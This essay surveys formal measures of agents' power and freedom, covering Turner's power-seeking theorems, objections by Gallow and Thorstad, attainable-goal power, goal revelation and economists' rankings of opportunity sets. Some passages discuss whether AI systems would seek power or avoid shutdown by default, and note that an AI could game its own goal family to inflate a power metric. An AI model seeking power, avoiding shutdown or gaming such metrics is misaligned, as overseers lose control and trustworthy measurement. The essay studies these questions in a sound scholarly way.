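The theorem can't rank the two keepers, because neither keeper's list contains a copy of the other's. A flawless keeper, who sets all three devices without fail, would do at least as well as Keeper A for every reward function, but the theorem doesn't apply to that pair either. A's choices lead to even chances of two outcomes, the flawless keeper's lead to certain outcomes, and relabelling the outcomes can't turn an even chance into a certainty. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that irregular randomness makes their conditions hard to meet.

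An action that leads to more POWER is not always the best one for most goals, because POWER is an average and a few very good results can dominate it. Suppose one action leads to a reward of 10 under one goal in ten and to nothing under the rest, while another always leads to 0.6. The first action averages 1, but the second is better for nine goals in ten. Turner and colleagues show that this can happen even with uniform rewards. In one of their small worlds, going north leads to a POWER of 3/4 and going north-east to 2/3, yet north-east is optimal for two thirds of reward functions.

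### Agents that don't choose perfectly

POWER assumes that the agent chooses perfectly, so it can overstate what the agent can do. For example, some choice of lottery ticket would win, but it seems wrong to say that a person buying a ticket has the power to win. Turner and colleagues therefore define a variant that uses the best policy the agent knows for each goal instead of the perfect one.

One of their examples amounts to a choice between two passages. The left passage leads to two open rooms. The right passage leads to one open room and two locked rooms whose codes the agent has almost no chance of guessing. If each room's reward is drawn uniformly from 0 to 1 and the agent is very patient, a perfect chooser scores 2/3 on the left and 3/4 on the right. An agent without the codes also scores 2/3 on the left, but only 1/2 on the right. At the entrance to both passages, the agent scores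 1/2 if it acts at random, 3/4 once it knows how to reach the three open rooms, and 5/6 once it also has the codes.

Turner and Tadepalli extend the theorems to agents that are not optimal. They consider any procedure that makes a choice according to some setting, such as a utility function or a number. The procedure is "retargetable" from one set of outcomes to another if a fixed rearrangement turns every setting that favours the first set into one that favours the second. Then, among the rearranged versions of any setting, at least as many favour the second set as the first. If n rearrangements do this without producing the same setting twice, at least n times as many favour the second set as the first.

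For example, suppose a player has a dial numbered 1 to 6 and walks into the ghost only when the dial is at 1. The player isn't maximising anything, but changing the dial from 1 to any other number makes the player survive, so the player survives at five of the six settings. A player who walks into the ghost whatever the dial shows isn't retargetable, so the theorem doesn't apply.

The extension is very general, but a larger set of outcomes does not always mean more power. Turner and Tadepalli also consider the first move in *Montezuma's Revenge*, an adventure game with five possible actions. If an agent picks the action with the highest immediate reward, at least four times as many reward functions lead it to choose another action as lead it to choose "down". The same is true of "jump" and every other single action. A larger set indicates more power only when entering it keeps more possibilities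 open, as in the Pac-Man example.

### Whether real agents would behave this way

The theorems are relevant to a debate about whether advanced AI systems would seek power by default. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow objects that something can be useful for many goals without being worth pursuing. A billion dollars would help most people, but few try to get it, because trying would take time and might fail.

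Gallow also draws an agent's desires at random, but lets the agent care about everything in a possible world, including what it did to bring that world about. In a single choice between two acts, each act is then equally likely to be the better one. With three or more acts, if the desires follow a bell curve, acts with more certain results are more likely to be best, because the value of a gamble is an average and so is rarely extreme. If two acts have certain results and the third is an even gamble between two other results, the gamble is best about 30% of the time, compared with 33% if all three were equally likely to be best.

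Gallow, like Turner and colleagues, finds a bias towards keeping options open when choices come in sequence. Suppose an agent sees a different prize each day for five days and must either take it, which ends the game, or wait. The first prize is the best of the five only one time in five, so the agent usually waits.

But this bias can favour dangerous options. Suppose an agent can either take a safe option that ends the game or play a round of Russian roulette, and faces the same choice again each time it survives. Only one plan takes the safe option immediately, while many plans play at least one round. According to Gallow, an agent with random desires that picks a plan and sticks to it is therefore much more likely to play. In reply to a commenter, Gallow noted that plans with more later choices are more numerous but also leave more to chance, and did not know which bias would be stronger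 in the commenter's case.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that the theorems don't establish what worries people in the AI debate, which is that an agent would seek enough power to disempower humanity permanently. The theorems concern agents that keep options open or avoid shutdown. An agent that wants to save whales benefits from being in a better position to save them, but that is little evidence of how much power it would seek.

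Thorstad's second objection is that we can learn little about how a particular agent will behave by counting variants. Suppose someone values helping an old lady across the street above robbing, blackmailing or murdering her. There are 24 ways to assign the four values to the four acts, and 18 of them put a crime at the top. But the person wasn't necessarily lucky to turn out decent, because upbringing and moral learning don't assign values at random. *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad 2024) applied an earlier version of this argument to AI developers. If the theorems assume nothing about how developers choose rewards, they show at most that developers should use some judgement.

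Turner and colleagues had conceded much of this. They wrote that some variants may be more likely than others, that designers usually try to specify good rewards, and that their results do not prove that a superintelligent system would seek power. But they argued that it may still be hard to find a reward function that avoids harmful power-seeking. Turner and Tadepalli add that people want AI systems they can direct to many different tasks, and that this flexibility makes a system retargetable. They also caution that a trained system may not pursue the reward its developers used to train it.

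Tarsney, who models choices as decision trees, answers that Gallow and Thorstad show a lack of support for the claim that agents seek power by default, but don't disprove it. If the tendency exists, developers would struggle to be confident, before deploying a system, that training had removed it. Both sides could accept the theorems and still disagree about how well training shapes an agent's goals, which is an empirical question.

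These objections don't affect POWER as a measure of ability, but another of Thorstad's does. Suppose designers replace the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states in which the agent only counts sheep. The agent can move between any two of these states but can never leave the network. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that entering it is optimal for most reward functions. If it has 99 states, the agent can also stay in any of them, and rewards are independent and uniform, then an agent in Dreamland scores 0.99, while a flawless keeper who controls the whole pumping station scores 0.889.

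Thorstad is sympathetic to the answer that a sophisticated agent would see all the dream states as much the same. If they all share one reward, Dreamland's score falls to 0.5, the same as an ordinary shutdown. But then someone has to decide which states are different enough to need separate rewards, and counting states is no longer enough to show that most goals favour avoiding shutdown.

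## How many goals an agent can attain

Dreamland scores well because every state in it can carry a high random reward, whether or not anyone would want to be there. Heitzig and Potham instead start from a list of goals, each of which an agent either attains or doesn't. Their measure, attainable-goal power, counts how many of these the agent could attain. Dream states add nothing to this count if no goal on the list concerns them. The idea comes from the capability approach, which the economist Amartya Sen began. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Capability Approach*, capabilities are what people can do or be if they choose, such as travel or be well nourished. Counting people's possessions isn't enough to measure their capabilities, because a bicycle doesn't help its owner travel if a flood has washed the road away.

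### Attaining one goal

Heitzig and Potham first ask how likely the agent would be to attain a goal if it were pursuing that goal. The answer is a discounted probability, C, which follows three rules:

- If the present state satisfies the goal, C is 1.
- If the process has ended in a state that doesn't satisfy the goal, C is 0.
- Otherwise, C is the discount factor times the average value of C one step later.

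Suppose a worn switch lights a lamp with probability 0.6 at each press, and the agent has time for two presses. With a discount factor of 0.9, C is 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.9² × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.734. Without discounting, C would be 0.84, the probability of lighting the lamp within two presses.

Six axioms about attaining a single goal determine only the general form of this rule. They would also allow a transformation of the values before averaging and another one after. Heitzig and Potham say they chose simple multiplication by a discount factor for pragmatic reasons.

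### Combining the goals

The second step combines the values for all the goals into a score in bits:

I = log₂ Σ C(g)^ζ,

where the sum runs over every goal g in the family and the exponent ζ (zeta) is greater than 1. Free and certain choice among k goals is still worth log₂ k bits. Goals that the agent might fail to attain count for less than their probability, because raising a number between 0 and 1 to a power above 1 makes it smaller. With an exponent of 2, a goal with an even chance of success counts as a quarter of a certain one.

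Seven axioms lead to this formula:

- Neutrality: the score depends on how attainable the goals are, not on which goals they are.
- Monotonicity: the score rises smoothly whenever any goal becomes more attainable.
- Independence: if a goal is equally attainable in two situations, it has no effect on which of them ranks higher.
- Unreachable goals: adding a goal that the agent has no chance of attaining changes nothing.
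- Reliability: taking some probability of success away from a less attainable goal and giving it to a more attainable one raises the score.
- Delay: multiplying every C by the same factor, as an equal delay would, does not change which situation ranks higher.
- Composition: if two situations don't affect each other and every goal combines a goal from each, the scores add up.

The first three axioms imply, by a theorem of the economist Gérard Debreu, that the score is an increasing function F of a sum Σ f(C), with the same function f applied to every goal. The axiom about unreachable goals makes f(0) equal to 0 and keeps f and F the same for lists of any length. The reliability axiom makes f curve upward. For example, if f(C) = C², two goals at 0.5 give a sum of 0.5, while goals at 0.3 and 0.7 give 0.58.

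The delay axiom then excludes every upward curve except a power of C. If f(C) were C + C³, for example, one certain goal would contribute 2, and two goals at 0.6 would contribute 1.63 in total. A delay that halved every C would change these totals to 0.625 and 0.654, reversing the ranking. C² keeps the same ranking, with totals of 1 and 0.72 before the delay and 0.25 and 0.18 after it. Logarithms and negative powers would also preserve the ranking, but they are undefined at C = 0, which is the value for a goal that is out of reach.

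The composition axiom determines F. If an agent attains one goal with probability 0.8 and an unrelated one with probability 0.5, it attains both with probability 0.4. So when every goal on one list is paired with every goal on another, the probabilities for the pairs add up to the product of the two lists' sums. F has to turn this product into an addition, which a logarithm does.

The reliability axiom is the easiest to reject. Suppose one agent can attain any of three goals with certainty, and another can attain any of eight with probability 0.5. With an exponent of 1, the second agent scores 8 × 0.5 = 4, which is higher than the first agent's 3. With an exponent of 2, the second agent's score falls to 8 × 0.5² = 2, while the first agent's stays at 3. Heitzig and Potham wanted an objective for AI systems that would reduce people's uncertainty, which is a good reason for the axiom in that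 setting. Someone who only wants to describe how much power people have could reasonably use an exponent of 1.

### The keepers and their goals

Heitzig and Potham suggest an exponent of 2. If the goals are the eight exact settings of the pumping station, Keeper A attains each with probability 0.5 and scores log₂(8 × 0.25) = 1 bit. Keeper B attains each with probability 0.729 and scores log₂(8 × 0.531) = 2.09 bits. But if the goals are the four settings of the gate and the lamp, A scores higher. A third possible family has six simple goals, one for turning each of the three devices on and one for turning each off.

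| Goal family | Keeper A (bits) | Keeper B (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Eight exact settings | 1 | 2.09 |
| Four gate-and-lamp settings | 2 | 1.39 |
| Six single-device goals | 2.17 | 2.28 |

Changing the exponent would not reverse the first two rankings, because within each of those families all of a keeper's goals are equally attainable. The order in these rankings depends entirely on whether the goals mention the pump.

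The composition axiom lets us separate each device's contribution to the scores for exact settings. A gets 1 bit from the gate and 1 bit from the lamp. The pump has two possible settings, and A attains either with probability 0.5, so it contributes log₂(2 × 0.5²) = −1 bit. B gets 0.70 bits from each device. Adding the pump to the goals therefore lowers A's score by 1 bit and raises B's by 0.70 bits.

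If the pump were rusted in place, A would attain one of its two settings with certainty and the other never, so the pump would contribute 0 bits. A therefore scores higher with a pump that never moves than with one that moves at random, whereas A's empowerment is 2 bits in both cases. Heitzig and Potham intend the negative scores. They describe an agent that faces k equally likely outcomes and can't influence them as one whose surroundings hold all the power, so its score should be as far below zero as the score of an agent in full control is above zero. The helpless agent scores (1 − ζ) log₂ k and the agent in full control scores log₂ k, so the exponent ζ must be exactly 2. This argument will not persuade anyone who thinks that having no influence should always score 0.

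Allowing negative scores also lets irrelevant detail lower an agent's power. If every goal also specified the results of ten coin tosses in the next town, each keeper would lose 10 bits. Heitzig and Potham's full definition prevents negative scores by requiring every state to satisfy at least one goal, so the agent's current state contributes 1 to the sum. The scores in the table count only the settings that follow the keeper's choice, as in Heitzig and Potham's own single-choice examples.

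Overlapping goals create the opposite problem. If all three devices are rusted in place, the station still satisfies three of the six single-device goals, so a keeper who can change nothing scores log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits. That score reflects luck in Barry's sense, not power. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025), an earlier version of the theory, suggests choosing the goals so that every possible course of events satisfies exactly one. The eight exact settings meet this condition, and with them the keeper of the rusted station scores 0.

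### Who should choose the goals

Because the choice of goals can reverse a ranking, it matters who chooses them. A consultant who wanted to show that Keeper A was more powerful could leave the pump out of the list, and nothing in the formula would reveal the bias. Heitzig and Potham warn that a family of goals can distort the score if it lists some kinds of goal in many variations, or makes some goals much broader than others. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues note that an AI system that had to increase people's power could game the choice of its own goal family. It might, for example, favour goals that people can already attain.

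Heitzig and Potham hope to derive the list from the general knowledge about human goals that large language models contain. This would require statistics about what people tend to want, but no information about the person whose power is being measured. It would also tend to miss unusual goals. If almost nobody wants to keep bees on a roof, a city could ban rooftop hives without lowering anyone's score, even though the ban would take something important from a few people.

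Proponents of the capability approach have faced the same question for decades. Martha Nussbaum bases a list of central capabilities on the requirements of human dignity. She wants national constitutions to guarantee everyone each capability up to a certain threshold, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sen's Capability Approach* explains. Sen (2004), in *Capabilities, Lists, and Public Reason*, opposes any "fixed and final" list. Measuring poverty and assessing human rights call for different capabilities, and Sen argues that public discussion should select and weigh them for each purpose. Jansson (2015), in *Sen's Perfectionist 'Reason To Value'*, replies that this procedure isn't neutral either, because it assumes that deliberation is valuable before anyone has deliberated about its value.

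Public discussion is a reasonable way to choose goals for a poverty statistic. It is less suitable for detecting when a majority takes power from a minority, because the majority may leave out the goals it has blocked. A list meant to detect this would have to include goals that most people find pointless or objectionable. In either case, whoever benefits from a high score should not choose the list.

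Weighting the goals would make the choice less abrupt, because a goal could count partially. Heitzig and Potham (2025) consider giving more plausible goals more weight in the sum. With the six single-device goals, the keepers tie if each pump goal has about 68% of the weight of each other goal. A higher weight puts B ahead and a lower one puts A ahead. The weights could also change as an observer learns about a person. If all the weight ends up on the person's actual goal, the score depends only on their chance of achieving it.

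Heitzig and Potham describe a version that avoids choosing goals by treating every state, or every possible course of events, as a goal. No one can then leave out an inconvenient goal, but the result depends on how finely someone has divided the world into states.

### Agents that make mistakes

C depends on a model of how the agent behaves, mistakes included. A simple model, with a rationality parameter β, makes the right option e^β times as likely as any particular wrong one. When k options lead to k different goals, the probability of choosing correctly is

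e^β / (e^β + k − 1).

A longer menu offers more goals but makes each one harder to attain. Suppose a diner is 20 times as likely to order the right dish as any particular wrong one. With an exponent of 2, the diner's power depends on the length of the menu as follows:

| Dishes on the menu | Chance of ordering the right one | Power (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.83 | 1.80 |
| 19 | 0.53 | 2.40 |
| 100 | 0.17 | 1.50 |

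Heitzig and Potham show that the best menu length is about (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1), which is 19 dishes in this example. The diner's empowerment, in contrast, is log₂ k bits for a menu of k dishes. It grows with every added dish because it is calculated as if the diner could use the menu perfectly.

Even with the best menu, the diner gets the wrong dish almost half the time, which few people would call good. With an exponent of 3, the best menu would have about ten dishes and a success rate of about 69%. The result also depends on the assumption that each extra dish is equally likely to be chosen by mistake. An alphabetical index can have thousands of entries without making any of them much harder to find, so the model describes a confusing menu better than a well-organised one.

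A delay can also increase the power of an agent that makes mistakes. Heitzig and Potham consider a machine that does one of two tasks on command, for a person who gives the wrong answer one time in ten. Each answer takes one step, and the discount factor is 0.99. If the machine obeys at once, C is 0.891 for each task and the person has 0.67 bits of power. If it asks for confirmation once, and starts again whenever the two answers differ, C rises to 0.964 and the person has 0.89 bits. Asking for confirmation twice lowers the score to 0.88 bits, because the extra delay reduces it more than the extra accuracy raises it. In the 2025 version, which did not discount the first round of questions, asking twice gave the highest score.

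Knowledge affects the score in a similar way. The 2025 paper describes a machine with two buttons, each for a different task. If the buttons are labelled, a careful person can get either task done and scores 1 bit. Without labels, the person has to guess, attains either goal with probability 0.5 and scores −1 bit. That is worse than the 0 bits the person would score with a machine that always did the first task. In the rewired lift, a rider who still trusts the labels scores minus infinity, the logarithm of zero, while one who has learned the new wiring scores 2 bits. The mechanic therefore took power only from riders who don't know about the change.

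Heitzig and Potham also tested whether a machine could learn to increase a person's power without knowing what the person wanted. They simulated a small grid with a robot, a human, a key and a locked door. The human wanted to reach a square behind the door but could not open it. The robot wasn't given the human's goal, and its reward depended only on the human's power, with every open square as a possible goal. They trained the robot five times from different random starting points. Each time it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the human's way.

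The experiment shows that the score can guide a learning system through several steps, at least in one small world with one human. It doesn't show that attainable-goal power is better than empowerment for this purpose. Opening the door also adds squares that the human can reach, so a robot that maximised the human's empowerment over a long enough horizon would have a reason to open it too.

### What outcomes reveal about goals

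If every outcome is a goal and the agent chooses perfectly, attainable-goal power and empowerment differ only when results are uncertain. Heitzig and Potham prove that with an exponent of 1, attainable-goal power is then at least as high as empowerment. Keeper A scores 2 bits on both, but Keeper B has 2.54 bits of attainable-goal power and only 1.59 bits of empowerment. B's empowerment is lower because B's devices can go wrong in seven ways, which makes it hard to work out B's choice from the result. Attainable-goal power depends only on how often B succeeds.

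Ruiz-Serra and colleagues connect the two measures through a third quantity, goal revelation. Suppose an observer knows that a person has one of N equally likely goals, but not which one. Goal revelation is the average number of bits that the observer learns about the goal by watching what happens. Provided that no course of events satisfies two goals, and that the starting state satisfies none, four quantities always come in this order:

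floor from attainable-goal power ≤ goal revelation ≤ realised influence ≤ empowerment.

The left-hand inequality holds because an observer can guess the goal by checking which one came true. If people usually attain their goals, this guess is usually right. Fano's inequality, a result from information theory, converts the rate of correct guesses into a minimum number of bits, which is the floor. For scores of at least 0, the floor rises with attainable-goal power.

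Realised influence is the number of bits that the person's actual behaviour carries into the course of events. Goal revelation can't exceed it, because a goal affects the world only through what the person does. The two are equal if the person's goal and what they have seen so far fully determine their actions, but differ if the person also acts at random. For example, a keeper who fiddles with the lamp while thinking influences the lamp without revealing anything about their goal.

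Realised influence can't exceed empowerment, which is a maximum over all possible behaviour. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues use the version based on directed information.

For the keepers, with the eight exact settings as goals and an exponent of 2, the order looks like this:

| Quantity (bits) | Keeper A | Keeper B |
|---|---|---|
| Floor from attainable-goal power | 0.08 | 0.69 |
| Goal revelation | 2 | 1.59 |
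| Realised influence | 2 | 1.59 |
| Empowerment | 2 | 1.59 |

The floor is higher for B, but every quantity above it is higher for A. The theorem orders the quantities for each agent, but how different agents rank can still depend on which quantity is used to compare them.

Both keepers reveal less than the full 3 bits about their goals. Keeper A loses 1 bit because two goals that differ only in the pump's setting lead to the same useful actions, so no observer could tell them apart. Keeper B acts differently for every goal, but it loses 1.41 bits because faulty devices hide some of the difference. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that a goal can stay hidden only in these two ways, and that the two losses add up exactly to the missing bits.

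### Influence over things nobody wants

A person can have high empowerment and still be unable to attain any of their possible goals. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove this with a person in a hall with a board of seven toggles and four doors, each leading to a different room. The person's goal is to enter one particular room, and they have three steps in which to act. An assistant can make either the doors or the toggles work, but not both.

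If the toggles work, the person can at each of three steps flip any one of them or wait, which gives 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 distinguishable courses of events, or 9 bits of empowerment. If the doors work, the person can enter one of four rooms at one of the three steps, or wait throughout, which gives 13, or 3.70 bits. An assistant that maximised the person's empowerment would therefore choose the toggles and keep the person out of every room. Attainable-goal power is 2 bits with the doors and minus infinity with the toggles.

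Klyubin and colleagues' original definition, which counts only the final state, leads to the same choice. Three steps can produce 64 different settings of the board, or 6 bits, while the doors lead to only five final positions, or 2.32 bits. Adding toggles can make the difference arbitrarily large.

This is a strong objection to using empowerment as an assistant's goal, but it depends on which goals are listed. The toggles are useless, and the doors matter more, only because no listed goal involves the toggles. Someone who enjoys making patterns might value the board more than the rooms. Heitzig and Potham's version in which every course of events is a goal would also favour the board, by about 9.2 bits to less than 5 if there is almost no discounting. That version avoids the need to choose goals, but it loses the advantage that the example is meant to demonstrate.

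### Outcomes that reveal a goal and never satisfy it

Goal revelation isn't a substitute for attainment either, as an interface with crossed wires shows. In Ruiz-Serra and colleagues' example, a person has one of two goals. A working interface brings about the goal they pursue with probability 0.9, and otherwise produces a failure that looks the same for both goals. An observer therefore learns the goal nine times in ten and learns nothing otherwise, so goal revelation is 0.9 bits.

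Suppose somebody swaps the connections and the person carries on as before. Whoever wants the first outcome now gets the second with probability 0.9, and whoever wants the second gets the first with the same probability. An observer who knows about the swap can still identify the goal nine times in ten, so goal revelation stays at 0.9 bits. But the chance of success falls from 0.9 to 0, and attainable-goal power with an exponent of 2 falls from 0.70 bits to minus infinity. Any quantity that ignores which goal belongs to which outcome stays the same after the swap, so an assistant that tried to maximise goal revelation would have no reason to fix the wiring.

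As with the rewired lift, the loss lasts only until the person notices the swap and begins to press the other button.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also derive a lower limit on goal revelation that researchers could calculate from records of what people tried to do and what happened. Unlike the floor, it allows goals to overlap. It compares the rate at which people attain the goal they pursue, p, with the rate at which the same events would satisfy a goal picked at random, q:

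p log₂(p/q) + (1 − p) log₂((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

If people succeed 80% of the time and a random goal would come true 20% of the time, the limit is 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 2 = 1.2 bits. If both rates are 80%, it is 0, because people do no better than chance. If the rates are instead 20% for people and 80% for random goals, the limit is again 1.2 bits, as with the crossed wires, so anyone using it must check which rate is higher. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues propose it for monitoring how much influence users keep over a deployed system. They warn against training the system to raise it, because that would corrupt the measurement.

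### How often the measures agree

The toggle board and the crossed wires are extreme cases, so Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also compared the measures in 1,000 random environments with 50 states each. In every state the agent had eight actions, each with randomly drawn probabilities of leading to five outcomes, which were also the five goals. The agent always chose the action most likely to attain its goal, and the exponent was 1.

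Empowerment averaged 0.585 bits, goal revelation 0.497 and the floor 0.274. Fully revealing which of five goals the agent had would give 2.32 bits. Goal revelation fell short of this mainly because chance hid the agent's choice, which accounted for 1.687 of the missing bits. Only 0.138 were missing because different goals led to the same action.

They calculated rank correlations to see whether the measures ranked states in the same order. A rank correlation is 1 if two measures give the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. In this setting, the floor always ranks states in the same order as attainable-goal power.

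| Measures compared | Average rank correlation | Same best state |
|---|---|---|
| Empowerment and goal revelation | 0.75 | 57.8% |
| Goal revelation and the floor | 0.62 | 41.8% |
| Empowerment and the floor | 0.58 | not reported |

A correlation of 0.58 means that, ignoring ties, two measures rank about 79% of pairs of states in the same order. The best state was the same under both measures 41.8% of the time, compared with the 2% expected by chance with 50 states. When the best states differed, the difference was often small. The state with the highest floor was in the top tenth for goal revelation in 88.2% of environments.

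These environments favoured agreement because every outcome was a goal and no one had crossed any wires. Even so, the correlation between empowerment and goal revelation fell as the numbers of actions and outcomes grew, from 0.86 with four actions and three outcomes to 0.70 with twelve actions and eight outcomes. Empowerment may therefore be an acceptable stand-in for attainable-goal power when a world is small and people might want any of its outcomes. Most real environments are much larger and, like the toggle board, contain many differences that nobody cares about.

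## Counting options and counting paths

Economists who study freedom of choice have faced a simpler version of the toggle board problem. They compare opportunity sets, which are lists of options from which a person can pick one, by how much freedom each offers. Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, proved that the only way to rank these sets that satisfies three plausible axioms is to count the options in each.

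### Three axioms that force a count

Ryan (2012), in *Freedom of Opportunity*, states the axioms for a ranking that is transitive, meaning that if one set ranks at least as high as a second, and the second at least as high as a third, then the first ranks at least as high as the third:

- No choice: any two sets with a single option offer equal freedom.
- Strict monotonicity: two different options offer more freedom than either of them alone.
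- Independence: adding the same new option to two sets doesn't change which of them ranks higher.

The proof works by swapping options. A set containing only a train ties with a set containing only a ferry. By independence, they still tie if we add a tram to both, then a bicycle to both, and so on. Replacing one option with another therefore never changes how much freedom a set offers. Enough replacements turn any set into any other set of the same size, so all sets of the same size tie.

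Larger sets must then rank above smaller ones. A train and a tram together rank above the train alone, and adding a ferry to both sets shows that some set of three options ranks above some set of two. Since all sets of three tie with one another, and so do all sets of two, every set of three ranks above every set of two. Adding more options in the same way extends the result to all larger sizes.

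When each action has only one possible result, this ranking agrees with empowerment. It also shares empowerment's weakness of ignoring how much the options differ. Suppose one traveller can take a train or a blue bus, and another can take a red bus or a blue bus. Each has two options, so the theorem ranks them as equally free, although the second traveller chooses only a colour. By the same count, a hundred identical buses painted different colours would be a hundred options.

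The first case is a problem for independence. Even if a train alone and a red bus alone offer equal freedom, adding a blue bus gives the train passenger a real alternative but the bus passenger almost a duplicate. The painted fleet is a problem for strict monotonicity, and so is an example from Potoms and Lauwers, who add "being beheaded at dawn" to twelve equally good options. They quote Pattanaik and Xu's own view that such an option would not normally increase freedom.

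### Discounting near-duplicates

One repair is to count kinds of option. In 2000 Pattanaik and Xu proposed sorting the options into the fewest groups whose members are all similar to each other, then counting the groups. The two buses form one group and the train another, so repainting one of the buses doesn't raise the count. The method is easy to use because it needs only a yes-or-no judgement of whether each pair of options is similar. But Nehring and Puppe, in *Diversity*, point out that degrees of similarity often matter too. They also discuss a rule that ranks a set by its two most dissimilar members. Under that rule many moderate differences can't outweigh one large one, so a bus and a helicopter could offer more freedom than a bus, a train, a ferry and a bicycle.

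If the options are points on a scale, one can measure their range. Adding a setting of 20 degrees to a thermostat that offers 15 and 25 doesn't increase the range, but adding 30 does. Ryan attributes this approach to Marlies Klemisch-Ahlert, who also combined range with the number of options. Range alone would be a misleading measure for someone who finds both 15 and 25 degrees unbearable.

*On Diversity* (Weitzman, 1992) measures a set's diversity using numerical distances between its options. In the simplest version, each new option adds to the total its distance from the nearest option already in the set. Suppose the first option is worth 10, the train is at distance 10 from either bus, and the buses are at distance 1 from each other. The train and the blue bus are then worth 20, the two buses 11, and all three vehicles 21.

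The result can depend on the order in which we add the options. Suppose a family can choose among three holiday cottages, at kilometres 0, 4 and 6 of a straight road. Adding them in that order gives 10 + 4 + 2 = 16, but adding the two end cottages first gives 10 + 6 + 2 = 18. For every order to give the same result, the two largest distances among any three options must be equal, as they are for the train and the buses. Weitzman's more general rule does not need this condition, but Nehring and Puppe object that under it an option can add more to a large set than to a smaller part of that set.

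*A Theory of Diversity* (Nehring and Puppe, 2002) replaces distances with attributes. Each attribute has a weight, and a set's score is the total weight of the attributes that at least one of its members has. Suppose "runs on rails" and "runs on the road" each weigh 5, and each bus colour weighs 1. The train and the blue bus score 5 + 5 + 1 = 11, while the two buses score 5 + 1 + 1 = 7. The red bus adds 6 points if the train is the only other option, but only 1 if the blue bus is also there.

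This method needs much more information than pairwise distances provide. Ten options have 45 pairwise distances but 1,023 possible attributes, one for every group of options that might share something. Distances are enough in some cases, for example when the attributes form a family tree, but not in general. Suppose one flat is cheap and central, a second is central and quiet, and a third is quiet and cheap. In another town, all three flats have a kitchen, and one also has a garden, another a balcony and the third a pool. If every attribute has a weight of 1, each flat in either town scores 2 and any two flats from the same town score 3. But all three flats together score 3 in the first town and 4 in the second, so the scores for single flats and pairs don't determine the score for all three.

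### Preferences, values and Carter's objection

Economists normally rank opportunity sets by the best option in each, as Ferreira and colleagues explain in *Freedom counts*. This ranking requires knowing what the person prefers. It implies that buses add nothing for someone who always prefers the train, and that a government that abolished them would not reduce that person's freedom.

Foster (1993), in *Notes on Effective Freedom*, compares sets of options using a list of preferences that the person might have. One set offers at least as much freedom as another if, under every preference on the list, its best option is at least as good as the other's. Suppose some travellers prefer trains, others prefer buses, and nobody cares about colour. The train and the blue bus offer more freedom than the two buses, because train lovers do better and bus lovers do equally well. The option of being beheaded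 adds no freedom unless the list includes a preference for it. Foster shows that, depending on the list, the method can reproduce either the best-option ranking or Pattanaik and Xu's count. The method leaves some pairs unranked, such as a train alone and a bus alone. Somebody also has to decide which preferences are reasonable enough to list.

Sen's approach also requires a judgement about value. Alkire (2008) writes in *Concepts and Measures of Agency* that agency concerns goals that people value and have reason to value. Alkire imagines two people who own the same land and tools. One loves farming, while the other wants to play the guitar in the city but stays to look after ageing parents. Only the first can pursue the work they want. An observer can see this difference only by knowing each person's aims and judging whether those aims are reasonable.

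Alkire notes that this definition excludes evil from agency and so can't be used to analyse oppression, cruelty or theft. That is a serious drawback in a measure of power, because a police chief who can imprison anyone without trial is very powerful even if nobody has good reason to value using that power.

The philosopher Ian Carter defends measuring freedom without judging the value of the options, a position that *Ian Carter's non-evaluative theory of freedom and diversity* critiques. Carter argues that freedom has "non-specific" value, meaning that it is worth having options even when we can't say which ones are valuable. People don't know what they will want in ten years or what they will discover by trying things, so they have reason to want options whose value they can't yet judge. If we measured freedom by the value of the options, the claim that people should have more freedom would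 mean only that they should have more valuable options.

Carter proposes to measure how much physical action is open to a person, in space and time. Two buses on the same road allow almost the same movements, so the second adds little, while a train to another valley adds more. The measure depends on physical facts instead of preferences, and it counts the police chief's options along with everyone else's. But the physical size of an action is not a reliable measure of its influence, since moving a pencil two centimetres on a ballot paper or a death warrant can matter more than walking across a county.

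*A Paradox for the Intrinsic Value of Freedom of Choice* argues from an impossibility theorem that freedom of choice is not valuable in itself. Even if that is right, we could still measure how much freedom of choice people have. Ryan separates the extent of freedom from its value, and a measure of power needs only the extent.

### From many routes to a good chance of arriving

These rankings treat every option on the list as available. Keeper B can aim at eight settings and Keeper A at four, so B ranks higher by count whether B's devices work nine times in ten or six times in ten. Counting the paths to a goal has the same problem, and the online essay *Agency — a derivation* shows how one might correct it step by step.

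The essay starts by counting the roads open to a commuter at a junction, but some of those roads may be dead ends. Counting whole routes includes what lies beyond the junction, and the numbers soon become huge. A commuter crossing a grid of ten blocks by ten, always moving toward the opposite corner, has 184,756 routes. But this count gives every route equal weight, even if some follow highways and others follow gravel tracks where each block has a 50% chance of causing a flat tyre. A route with ten gravel blocks succeeds only about once in a thousand tries.

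The next step is to weight each route by its chance of success. Suppose three roads lead to a hospital and each is open with probability 0.6. The weighted count is 3 × 0.6 = 1.8, which is the average number of open roads. Someone who needs the hospital cares more about whether at least one road is open. If the roads open and close independently, all three are closed with probability 0.4³ = 0.064, so at least one is open with probability 0.936.

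Now suppose all three roads cross the same bridge, which is open with probability 0.6, and are otherwise always clear. Each road is still open with probability 0.6 and the weighted count is still 1.8, but the chance of reaching the hospital is only 0.6. Building more roads across the bridge would not change that chance, but repairing the bridge so that it is open with probability 0.7 would raise it to 0.7.

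Roads can also fail together without sharing a bridge. Suppose a storm closes all three roads one day in five, and on other days each is open with probability 0.75, independently of the others. Each road is open 0.8 × 0.75 = 60% of the time, as before. But at least one is open with probability 0.8 × (1 − 0.25³) = 0.79, compared with 0.936 for independent roads. Separate records for each road would not show this difference.

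| Three roads, each open 60% of the time | Average number open | Chance that at least one is open |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1.8 | 0.936 |
| Closed together by storms one day in five | 1.8 | 0.79 |
| All crossing one bridge | 1.8 | 0.6 |

Near-duplicates therefore matter for paths as well as options, but the test for paths is whether the same event can close them. A red bus and a blue bus from rival companies offer almost the same experience, but the second is valuable if the first company's drivers go on strike. A train and a bus are very different ways to travel, but a flood can stop both if they run through the same valley.

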